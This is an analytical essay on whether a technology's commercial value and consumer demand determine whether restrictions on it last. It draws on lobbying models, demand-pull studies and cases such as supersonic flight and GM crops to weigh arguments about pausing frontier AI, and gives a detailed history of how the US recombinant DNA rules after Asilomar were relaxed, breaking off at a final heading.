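# Commercial Value, Demand, and Whether Restrictions on Technologies Last

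## The claim that valuable technologies cannot be held back for long

Governments, professional bodies and scientists have sometimes limited what people may build, sell or study. Some of these limits soon weakened. In the mid-1970s molecular biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms, and the US rules that followed loosened within a few years. Other limits have lasted for decades. Farmers in most of the European Union grow no genetically modified (GM) crops, and the United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its land since 1973.

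Money is a common explanation for why some restrictions on technologies last and others don't. On this account, if many people want a product and firms can profit from it, buyers and sellers work against the restriction until it fails, whereas hardly anyone opposes a restriction on a product few people want, so it lasts. This matters for current policy because some writers infer from it that attempts to stop the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) will fail.

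### Three strengths of the claim

People who use commercial value to explain whether restrictions on technologies last make claims of different strengths. The mildest is that a restriction is less likely to last on a technology of high commercial value than on one of low value. A reader made a similar argument in a comment on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay about pausing AI on the forum LessWrong. The reader wrote that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, so the gains are easier to realize than those of nuclear power. The reader concluded only that policymakers will find it harder to support strict rules.

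A bolder version of the claim holds that commercial value is the best single predictor of whether a restriction lasts. Someone who knew only how much money was at stake would forecast better than someone who knew only how much the public feared the technology, or how easily inspectors could catch violators. There would still be exceptions, but fewer than under any rival rule of thumb.

The strongest version of this claim is that a lasting restriction on a very valuable technology is practically impossible. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, come closest to this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilization, and that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers its adopters quick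 and overwhelming economic or military advantages. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions such as the telephone, for which lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers describing nearly identical designs on the same day in 1876. They also cite similarities between isolated societies, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had no contact for more than 10,000 years but both developed irrigated farming, currency and monumental stone building. The essay also lists restrictions that failed, including Catholic monarchies' censorship of the printing press and US controls on encryption in the 1990s.

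Barnett and colleagues also discuss two cases that seem to contradict their thesis that humanity cannot forgo a transformative technology altogether. They say nuclear power was easy to constrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric plants do about the same job for nearly the same price. They accept human cloning as an apparently genuine counterexample, but say it proves little so far, because cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They also grant that governments may manage to delay a technology, without saying for how long. A thirty-year delay that ended in adoption would be a very long slowdown and still fit their thesis, so the thesis is compatible with a good deal of what advocates of slowing AI want.

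Two of the three had earlier been more cautious. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI that can replace human workers would push world economic growth to 30 percent a year, and whether regulation might prevent it. They reasoned that AI could multiply output many times over, which would discourage governments from restricting it and give everyone else strong reasons to remove or evade restrictions. They judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block such growth but did not rule it out. They also conceded that history offers little direct evidence, because few if any past technologies could have raised output tenfold.

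### Terms

A *restriction* is a law, rule, moratorium or enforced norm that limits the development or use of a technology. A *slowdown* is a period in which a technology advances or spreads more slowly than it would have without a restriction, as nuclear power did in the United States after regulation and public opposition raised the cost of building plants. A restriction can last a long time without causing much of a slowdown. England prohibited the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers for decades, but smugglers carried out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the policy did not meaningfully slow the spread of industrial technology.

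A slowdown is *lasting* if it persists for a decade or more despite attempts to end it. The definition requires such attempts because we can't learn how much opposition a rule can withstand if nobody wants to remove it. The American ban on supersonic flight has lasted far longer than a decade. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, proposed lifting it only in June 2026, after 53 years, as Maharishi (2026) reported in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*.

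A technology can be worth a great deal to the world and very little to anyone who could sell it, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of value. *Social value* is the whole benefit a technology would bring to everyone. A better method of forecasting the weather, for example, helps farmers and sailors who never pay the meteorologist who devised it. *Capturable value* is the part of the social value that identifiable firms or people could collect for themselves, such as the profit a drug company makes on a medicine while its patent runs.

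Companies usually capture only a small part of what their innovations are worth to society. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), studied US firms outside farming between 1948 and 2001 and found that most of the benefit of innovation went to consumers. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, he estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total gain. They kept about 7 percent in the first year, and that share then shrank by about a fifth annually, for reasons such as expiring patents and imitation by competitors. These are averages, and firms with well-defined products and strong patents may keep far more. Still, an estimate of a technology's value to society is a poor guide to how hard any company will fight for it.

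*Demand pull* is the influence of buyers' willingness to pay on which technologies are developed, adopted and defended. For example, patients who ask for a new drug and insurers who will pay for it exert demand pull on the companies that might make it. The phrase comes from innovation studies, where it has a narrower sense. The Open University's *5.4 Market (demand) pull*, a unit of a course on innovation management, describes a model in which customers' demand supplies the ideas and research only responds. According to *Pushes and Pulls*, a history of the idea, scholars took up that view in the 1960s as an alternative to the belief that scientific discovery drives invention, but few traces of the model remain in the literature today. The claim about restrictions does not depend on that model, because buyers may resent losing a product even if they had no part in inventing it.

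Value can also be either anticipated or realized. *Anticipated value* consists of the returns that investors, firms or governments expect before the product is sold, and these expectations can be badly wrong. The stock market value of American computer, software and telecommunications firms rose by roughly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus calculated that such a rise would be justified if the firms could capture 90 percent of the gains from a burst of innovation, but that the rates he had measured would justify a rise of only $400 billion. *Realized value* is the revenue and use that a technology already has, such as subscription income from an AI model that offices rely on every day. The difference may affect how reversible the pressure is. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates society's dependence on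 AI as difficult to reverse and the political influence of AI companies as reversible.

### A first sorting of the cases

Seven cases come up repeatedly in this debate. The grid below sorts them by commercial value and by what happened to the restriction.

| | Restriction faded | Restriction held |
|---|---|---|
| High commercial value | Recombinant DNA; medicines; the internet | Nuclear power; human challenge trials |
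| Low commercial value | None of the seven | GM crops in Europe; civil supersonic flight |

- Recombinant DNA: US authorities relaxed the safety rules within years, as laboratories and then companies took up the technique.
- Medicines: patients won faster approval of new drugs, although regulators kept the requirement to show that a drug works.
- The internet: US controls on strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s as the software spread online.
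- GM crops in Europe: the crops offered shoppers little they wanted, and most countries have kept them out of the fields.
- Civil supersonic flight: few airlines ever bought the aircraft, and the American ban over land has stood since 1973.
- Nuclear power: some countries banned it, and others regulated it until new plants became too expensive to build.
- Human challenge trials: researchers could test vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but ethics boards have kept such trials rare.

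Five of the seven fit the claim, which is presumably why it seems plausible, but several of the placements are open to dispute. Medicines only partly belong in the "faded" column. The restrictions may have caused the low value of GM crops and supersonic aircraft, since few firms will develop something they expect to be barred from selling. The entry for supersonic flight may also need revising soon, because a White House order directs the FAA to finish new noise standards by mid-2027, as Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*. Even if the ban ends on schedule, it will have lasted more than half a century.

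The grid's empty cell, for restrictions that faded when commercial value was low, may also be misleading. Even the mildest version of the claim compares how often restrictions fade when value is high with how often they fade when value is low. Restrictions on unwanted products must lapse from time to time, but hardly anyone writes about their repeal. Without those cases, the second rate is unknown, and the grid may make commercial value look like a better predictor than it is.

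### Who has studied the question

AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the effects of advanced AI, has collected cases that fit the claim poorly. Through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group wants to learn when worries about harm to others can overcome large, concrete incentives to pursue a technology. A case qualifies if an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concern about downsides that would not have fallen directly on that actor. The concern can be an ethical objection, a risk to people with no recourse, or a risk the decision-maker does not believe in. A company that drops a product because the product might bankrupt it does not qualify.

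The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then ask the same set of questions about each promising one. According to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by October 2023 they had investigated nuclear power, vaccine challenge trials and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate to limit warming). It also lists eleven other plausible cases that nobody had yet examined, including airships, fracking and "GMOs, in some countries".

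The collection contains no failures of resistance because the rule admits only technologies that somebody resisted. This suits its purpose, since it can still refute the claim that lasting restriction never happens. But it cannot show how often restriction succeeds, or whether money predicts the outcome better than another factor does.

Matthijs Maas, who has worked on AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, considers a much wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. He defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. His examples include the "death dust" radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up, a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs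 that states undertook or considered. He also records delays with other causes, such as the centuries in which nobody pursued mechanized sawmills in England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In online comments, Maas said his working list had about 160 candidates, which he had rated subjectively for how strong the restraint was and how well each case carries over to advanced AI.

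Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint has been, because they notice the weapons that result from failed arms control more than the technologies that nobody built. Observers also tend to decide afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked, so they miss cases in which decision-makers held back because of treaties, public pressure or fear of the risks. This is a fair warning about any tally of successes and failures, but it is less helpful for judging how commercial value affects restraint, because so many of his cases are weapons or state projects with no paying customers. Maas lists the absence of profitable uses during development among the features that seem to have made past restraint easier, and he finds that feature absent or weaker in AI, which agrees with the mildest version of the claim.

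A third study suggests possible rival predictors. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He picked them because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI and because they differ from one another. He singles out features such as agreement about the risks, the resources a developer needs, and whether there are physical assets that a government can monitor, but not commercial value.

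### What would count against the claim

Different evidence would refute each version. The boldest would be refuted by one clear case in which a restriction slowed a technology with very high capturable value for decades, and firms tried and failed to end the restriction. Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the AI Impacts case studies, argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that bans and heavy regulation have produced several worldwide pauses of about 50 years. But his colleague Rick Korzekwa, reviewing the same work in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), found it hard to tell who could have collected the money, and so whether the temptation was nearer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. He called this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. If most of the value was social and firms could have captured little of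 it, then nuclear power and challenge trials belong lower in the grid, and they don't refute the boldest version.

Defenders of the claim can make it true by definition if they respond to every restriction that held by saying the technology had good substitutes, slow returns or no obvious owner. A fair test requires estimating a technology's value from what investors and buyers expected before anyone knew how the restriction would fare, and only then looking at the outcome.

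The middle version would be wrong if some other feature predicted the outcomes better, or if the same technology had different outcomes in places where it was worth about the same. Nuclear power may be an example, since France built many plants and Italy banned them. Individual counterexamples would not refute the mildest version. That would take a broad sample of restrictions, including forgotten ones on products of little value, in which those on valuable technologies lasted just as long as the rest. Neither AI Impacts nor Maas set out to assemble such a sample.

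## How expected profit and consumer demand put pressure on a restriction

Several things must happen in turn before commercial value weakens a restriction. Someone must expect people to want the restricted product, and must expect to keep enough of what they pay to justify the effort. That prospect attracts founders and investors, who lose money every year the restriction stays in force. They look for a way to recover their losses, and officials either give in or refuse. The process can fail at any step. A product with millions of willing buyers may have no obvious seller, and a rich industry may spend years lobbying a legislature that has no reason to listen.

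### Five ways past a rule

The most direct route is to persuade officials to repeal or relax the rule. American scientists took this route against the rules on recombinant DNA. It requires an organized group with money or standing, and an official who can change the rule and defend the change in public. But repeal benefits every firm in the industry, including those that paid nothing toward the campaign, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Lobbying for repeal also tends to fail when another organized group wants to keep the rule, or when many governments would have to agree to drop it.

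An exemption is usually easier to win. The rule stays, but a particular user, such as a hospital or a licensed laboratory, no longer has to follow it. For example, *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) reports that railway companies in nineteenth-century Japan paid no tax on the land they used for railways. The benefit goes mainly to whoever asked for the exemption, so free-riding is less of a problem. Exemptions require a regulator with discretion and an applicant whose case differs from everyone else's. They are hard to get when people object to the technology itself, as many do to human cloning, because then every use of it seems objectionable. An exemption can even strengthen the rest of the rule, since the exempt firm no longer has a reason to fight it and may want its competitors to keep having to obey it.

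Firms can also relocate to a jurisdiction without the rule. Encryption is the standard example, because programmers outside the United States could write and publish software that US export controls did not reach. Relocation requires staff and equipment that can move, a host country with the right skills, and either customers there or a product that can cross back over the border. It does not help a business whose value depends on a particular place, such as an airline that wants to fly passengers at supersonic speed from New York to Los Angeles. It also fails if all the likely host countries adopt the same restriction.

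Evasion means breaking the rule and hiding it, as the smugglers did when they carried machines out of England. It works best when the equipment is small, the penalties are low, and the buyers can do without warranties, insurance and courts. Hidden production is generally less efficient, but it still limits what a government can do. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in an earlier version of the same paper, note that producers who can move to an informal sector will do so once regulation costs them more than the lost productivity would. Evasion fails for technologies that need large, visible sites, and it can backfire. In 1989 it emerged that some officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, had taken bribes to speed up approvals of generic drugs. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004) recount in *Market Size in Innovation* that the approval process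 for generics then became much slower.

Finally, a firm can redesign its product so that the rule no longer covers it. A chemist, for example, may alter a banned drug slightly so that the new molecule is not on the list. This works only if the rule defines its target by a feature that buyers don't care about and engineers can remove cheaply. Manufacturers do change their designs when costs change. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study of air conditioners sold at Sears, which became cheaper but hardly more efficient between 1960 and 1980, then much more efficient but hardly cheaper over the next decade. The study attributed the switch to higher energy prices. Redesign is less useful against a rule that targets the harm directly. To meet a noise limit, a manufacturer has to make its aircraft quieter, which is presumably the regulator's aim.

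Of the five, only repeal removes the restriction. The others can shorten a slowdown while the restriction remains in force, so counting only repeals would make restrictions look more effective than they are. The others may also make repeal less likely, because firms that have found a way around a restriction have less reason to pay for a campaign against it.

### When lobbying pays

A simple model shows how capturable value affects lobbying. A campaign for repeal pays when

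(rise in the chance of repeal) × (capturable share) × (yearly value) / (discount rate) > cost of lobbying.

The yearly value is the product's social value in a year of legal sale, and the capturable share is the part of that value that goes to the firms that lobby. The discount rate measures how much less a firm values money it will receive later. At a rate of 10 percent, an income of $1 a year forever is worth $10 today, which is why the formula divides by the rate.

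Suppose one restricted product would be worth $10 billion a year, and firms could capture 5 percent of that, or $500 million a year. Certain repeal would be worth $5 billion to them today. A second product would be worth only $1 billion a year, but a strong patent would let its maker capture 60 percent, which would make certain repeal worth $6 billion to that maker. If a campaign would raise the chance of repeal by ten percentage points, the firms selling the first product should spend up to $500 million on it, and the maker of the second up to $600 million. The maker of the second product therefore pushes harder for repeal, even though society loses ten times as much from the restriction on the first.

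These sums assume that the income starts within a year and never declines. If competitors eroded the captured share by a fifth every year, the rate Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general, the prize in the small market would fall from $6 billion to $2 billion. If instead the product needed ten more years of development after repeal, the prize would be worth about $2.3 billion today.

The number of firms also matters. If twenty equal firms shared the small market, each would gain $30 million from the ten-point rise. A $100 million campaign would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole, but no firm would pay for it alone. This problem is worse for consumers. In the large market they would gain $9.5 billion a year, but split among 100 million consumers that is only $95 each, and few people would organize a political campaign for that amount.

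The hardest term to estimate is the rise in the chance of repeal. It depends on public fear, opponents, and whether a legislator would lose votes by changing the rule, so it can be close to zero even when the potential profit is enormous. Anyone who uses the money at stake to predict whether a restriction will last is assuming that this term doesn't vary enough between technologies to matter.

### Becker's model of competing groups

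The formula covers only one side of a contest. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, by the economist Gary Becker (1983), models both sides. One group receives a subsidy, and another pays the tax that funds it. Each spends time and money on political pressure, and the outcome depends on each group's size, how efficiently it produces pressure, and how much additional pressure increases its influence. The outcome also depends on the *deadweight cost*, which is the part of the taxpayers' loss that nobody receives. For example, a tax that prevents a sale hurts the buyer and the seller without raising any money. Becker concluded that when deadweight costs rise, taxpayers press harder and the subsidized group presses less.

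A restriction fits the model if we treat it as a tax on the people who would make or buy the technology and a subsidy to those it protects. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to the people it protects and costs everyone else $120 million. The two sides have similar amounts at stake. If the technology then improves so much that the rule costs everyone else $400 million a year, its opponents can afford to spend far more than its supporters. On this reasoning, a restriction gets harder to sustain as the forbidden product becomes more valuable. This is probably the best theoretical argument that commercial value determines whether restrictions last.

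Yet the same model explains why some restrictions on valuable products should last. Becker presented his theory as reconciling the view that governments favor the powerful with the view that they correct market failures. If a rule costs an industry $400 million a year but spares its neighbors $600 million in pollution damage, the neighbors have more to fight for, and the rule should survive. In the model, a rule's survival depends on the value lost minus the harm avoided, and a sales forecast doesn't measure that harm.

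The model also makes assumptions that fit new technologies poorly. It assumes that politicians have no aims of their own and respond only to the balance of pressure from groups. It also assumes that these groups already exist and know what they stand to gain or lose, but the future customers of an undeveloped product may not know that a rule leaves them worse off. Heavy spending on lobbying also doesn't show that a rule is about to be lifted. *Rent Dissipation and the Social Cost of Price Policy* (Jay Coggins, 1992) simulated lobbying over prices and found that groups spent the most relative to the prize when they were evenly matched.

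### Whether demand calls forth technology

Before anyone lobbies, someone has to see a market and try to serve it. Economists have studied this early step much more closely than the later ones. Jacob Schmookler was the best-known advocate of demand pull, and argued that inventors work where they expect to profit. His *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) compared American railroad patents with railroad investment and share prices over roughly a century. All three rose and fell together in long swings, but patents usually turned one to three years after investment, so Schmookler inferred that the waves of invention were not causing the waves of investment.

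His 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, compared up to 23 industries by counting the patents on equipment that each would use, whoever had invented it. F. M. Scherer (1982) reports in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* that differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents, and that an industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents.

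Scherer repeated the test on 245 manufacturing industries, using patents that 443 large US corporations received in 1976 and 1977, and found a weaker relationship. Investment accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in patents on equipment, and in one version of the analysis a doubling of investment went with only about 60 percent more patents. For inventions in industrial materials, measures of demand accounted for less than 20 percent of the variation. Among the industries that produced the inventions, sales alone explained 24 percent of the variation in patenting. Sales and differences in technology, such as the rich scientific base of electronics and organic chemistry, together explained 81 percent. These results show that both demand and existing scientific knowledge matter.

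David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg (1979) had made a broader attack in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. They reviewed studies of innovation in individual firms that had named market demand as the dominant influence, and judged many of the findings invalid. Most of the studies defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term included influences with little connection to what economists mean by demand. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they also objected that researchers had selected cases by their outcome, left out basic research, and confused the spread of inventions with their origin. The same errors are easy to make when studying restrictions, since almost any rule that collapsed had some opponents who wanted the product, and a historian who starts from the collapse will find them.

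Acemoglu and Linn avoided one of the main problems in this literature, that a good product creates its own market, by using changes in the age of the US population, which drug companies do not control. As the baby boomers grew older, the potential market for drugs used by middle-aged people expanded, while the market for young people's drugs shrank. The economists calculated the potential market for 33 categories of drugs from population and income data and a late-1990s survey of spending by age, which covered about 28,000 people a year. They compared the results with FDA approvals between 1970 and 2000.

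A 1 percent increase in a category's potential market was associated with about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs, and a similar or slightly larger increase in drugs with a new active ingredient. Drug approvals probably rose roughly in proportion to the real market, because actual use also grew by about 4 percent for every 1 percent of potential growth. Approvals of drugs with new active ingredients responded most strongly to the market five years ahead. Since research begins long before approval, Acemoglu and Linn suggest that companies respond to expected changes in demand 10 to 20 years in advance.

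The result held in many checks but not all. When antibiotics were excluded, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell to 1.7 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The estimates also concern which drugs companies choose to develop, and total research may respond much less to total market size.

This is good evidence that expected buyers attract sellers, even years before there is anything to sell. It is much weaker evidence about restrictions, because every drug in the data needed approval from the same regulator. The companies chose products that would be profitable under the existing rules, and the study did not examine whether they changed those rules. Acemoglu and Linn suggested that the FDA might approve profitable drugs faster, but they had no data to test this.

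### Profits on the other side

A company that sells an old product may gain a great deal if the government restricts a newer one, so a technology that threatens a profitable industry can face well-funded opposition. In the fifteenth century, for example, the scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing in the city by 20 years.

In Comin and Hobijn's model, the makers of an old product pay legislators to regulate its replacement heavily. They already have profits and a lobby before the new industry exists, while the newcomers can't fund a lobby until they earn profits, and can't earn profits until the regulation is lifted. The newcomers also can't easily buy off the old industry by promising to compensate it later, because nobody can make that promise before the new industry exists, and the newcomers have no reason to keep it once they are established. The old industry's strategy fails if the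 new product is so much better that customers choose it despite the regulation, or if the old producers are too scattered and competitive to have much profit to spend.

In the 2005 version of Comin and Hobijn's model, a barrier could permanently keep out a modestly better technology. In the 2006 version, they assumed this could not happen, reasoning that political barriers do not in practice stop new technologies forever. Barnett and colleagues argue something similar about valuable technologies in general, but the study cannot count as evidence for that argument because its model assumes the conclusion.

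To test their theory, Comin and Hobijn used data on 20 technologies in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. They had no direct measure of lobbying, so they looked for indirect evidence. If incumbents were blocking competitors, weak courts, military rule and a lack of democracy should have slowed the spread of technologies that replaced a close predecessor, such as telephones, more than those that did not, such as personal computers. They found this pattern, and in the 2005 version of the paper they estimated that lobbies accounted for about half of the observed variation in how far technologies had spread.

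That figure depends on attributing the whole difference to lobbying, and on which technologies were judged to have a close predecessor. The 2005 version lists railways as having none, yet one of the two historical cases in the 2006 version is about Chinese boat owners and officials who fought railways to protect traffic on the waterways. The estimates changed little, though, when any single technology was dropped.

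In China, opponents of the railways blew up bridges, and builders struggled to get permits. By the end of the nineteenth century, China had 829 kilometers of track, while Spain, with about a nineteenth of the area, had 13 times as much.

The other case is Japan under military rule from 1932 to 1945. Japan had just caught up with France in telephones per person when its domestic manufacturers obtained limits on foreign investment. It then fell behind again and did not catch up until 1960. Several cement companies with modern machinery left the industry's cartel so that they could expand, but the cartel appealed to the government, which in December 1934 forced them to accept the cartel's limits on output. The controls on imported technology loosened gradually after the Second World War, when the military regime had gone, and telephones, cars and aircraft then spread quickly.

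## Recombinant DNA: how the rules made after Asilomar were relaxed

Expected profits probably hastened the later relaxation of US rules on recombinant DNA, but they don't explain the first changes well. Scientists paused some experiments in 1974, and the government issued strict safety rules in 1976. That year a biologist and an investor founded Genentech to sell products made with the technique. The committee in charge of the rules began drafting looser ones in January 1977, when Genentech had nothing to sell. The federal rules also never legally bound companies that took no federal money for the research. Most of the rules had gone by 1982, when US regulators approved the first such product, a human insulin.

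### What scientists feared

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts DNA with a restriction enzyme, a protein that breaks the molecule at particular points. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, so fragments cut by the same enzyme can join even if they come from different organisms. The researcher can splice a fragment containing a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides, and sometimes makes the protein the gene encodes, such as a human hormone.

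Much of the worry arose because most researchers used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object that the hybrid might end up in bacteria that live inside people. Donald Fredrickson (1991), who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. Early polio vaccines had already accidentally exposed many people to SV40. Researchers knew of no resulting rise in cancer, but they had not looked very thoroughly.

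In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a scientific meeting that he and a colleague had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. People now also feared that such experiments could create bacteria that drugs could not kill, or cause harmless bacteria to make toxins. Nobody had evidence that these bacteria would spread, but it was hard to find out without doing the experiments.

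### From a pause to federal rules

In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The committee also asked NIH, the main funder of American biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

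About 150 scientists held that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Two British researchers presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson thought the debate moved too fast for anyone to consider such evidence. On the last morning an overwhelming majority agreed to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. He had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without the proposed restrictions.

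NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. According to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, describes how they worked. Researchers had to match each permitted experiment to one of four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, required little more than trained staff and good laboratory practice. P3 required safety cabinets and air pressure low enough to stop air from flowing out of the room, and P4 required airlocks, a shower room and sealed cabinets that researchers reached into with gloves. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, which meant using weakened organisms that would probably die outside the laboratory.

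As of 1981, the guidelines prohibited researchers from releasing engineered organisms into the environment, cloning genes for certain toxins, or growing more than 10 liters of culture unless NIH accepted that the DNA was well understood and free of harmful sequences. The 10-liter limit hardly affected university laboratories, but a company could not supply a drug to many patients without exceeding it.

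### Cambridge and Congress

According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting on the day NIH issued the guidelines, about a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. The council settled for a temporary moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment while a board of residents studied the risks. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance that allowed the research but added some requirements to NIH's. A few other towns followed with their own ordinances, and Maryland and New York passed state laws. By 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment found little activity under any of them.

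Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. The proposals ranged from a total moratorium to licenses for laboratories and researchers, according to Johnson's (1982) brief for the Congressional Research Service, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. One major bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached the floor. Supporters of legislation disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter local rules. Others in Congress preferred to trust scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

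### What each revision permitted

NIH expected to revise the guidelines often but had written no procedure for doing so. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, says the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, partly because the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infectious disease. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) began work on a new version in January 1977 and published it that September. After two public hearings and a long review by the health department, the revision took effect in January 1979. It included a procedure for further changes, which then came quickly.

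| Revision | What became permitted | Commercial events |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Some experiments became exempt, and most others needed less containment. NIH could make exceptions to the prohibitions. | Four months earlier, Genentech and its partners had announced human insulin made in bacteria. |
| January 1980 | Most work with K-12 could go ahead at the lowest containment levels, and many researchers had to notify only a local committee. | The drug company Eli Lilly was preparing to make the insulin on a large scale. |
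| November 1980 | Containment requirements fell for more host organisms, and researchers no longer had to register most experiments with NIH. | Genentech had first sold shares to the public in October. |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts became exempt. | Lilly was testing the insulin in patients. |
| April 1982 | No kind of experiment remained forbidden outright, but some needed review beforehand by NIH or a local committee. | The FDA approved the insulin in October. |

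The changes removed most federal oversight within two years. After the November 1980 revision, researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and about 97 percent required no federal registration or review.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped to organize Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed going further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group led by Susan Gottesman rejected that idea. In February 1982 RAC voted 17 to 3 for her alternative, which kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

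### How the rules applied to Genentech and Lilly

Boyer founded Genentech in 1976 with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist. Insulin was an attractive first product because people with diabetes already bought it. Manufacturers extracted it from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1978 Lilly, which dominated the American market, agreed to produce insulin made by bacteria. European regulators also accepted the bacterial insulin.

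The prospects for other products were less certain, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* quotes the Office of Technology Assessment's "crude estimates" of billions of dollars a year for dozens of chemicals within 20 years. Companies could also hope to keep more of that value after June 1980, when the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms.

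NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing money. If a university received NIH funds for recombinant DNA research, all such research there had to comply, whoever paid for it. Other federal agencies applied the same rules to the scientists they funded. A company with no such funding could legally ignore the guidelines unless a local ordinance covered private research, as one did in Berkeley, California.

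According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the FDA announced in December 1978 that it intended to propose requiring private laboratories to follow the guidelines, but several respondents questioned its legal authority to do so. NIH instead added a procedure for voluntary compliance, with protection for trade secrets. This account contradicts the National Library of Medicine's less detailed overview, which states that the FDA and other agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines.

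Firms had good reasons to follow the guidelines voluntarily. If an engineered organism injured someone, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care, so a company that had ignored them would likely lose. Companies also knew that Congress might pass a law if they behaved badly. Compliance was fairly cheap for drug manufacturers, which already needed similar equipment to keep their products pure.

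RAC began reviewing companies' requests to grow cultures larger than 10 liters in September 1979. NIH approved some cultures of up to 750 liters on condition that its observers could visit the plants. But RAC had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, and NIH could not punish a company that broke its promises. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because RAC was giving its approval without authority to regulate. In May 1979 the committee had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the rules mandatory for everyone, but Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, kept them voluntary for industry.

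The rules still delayed some companies and cost them money. Two European groups got about a year's head start on cloning hepatitis B virus while the guidelines prohibited it in the United States, and some American drug companies had to build better containment facilities before they could begin. Many industry representatives also thought it unnecessary to seek a new approval each time they enlarged the same process. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies had disobeyed the rules. Companies that wanted weaker rules did not necessarily oppose the whole system, since they could object to the paperwork and still prefer it to an act of Congress.

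### Was it money, evidence or lobbying?

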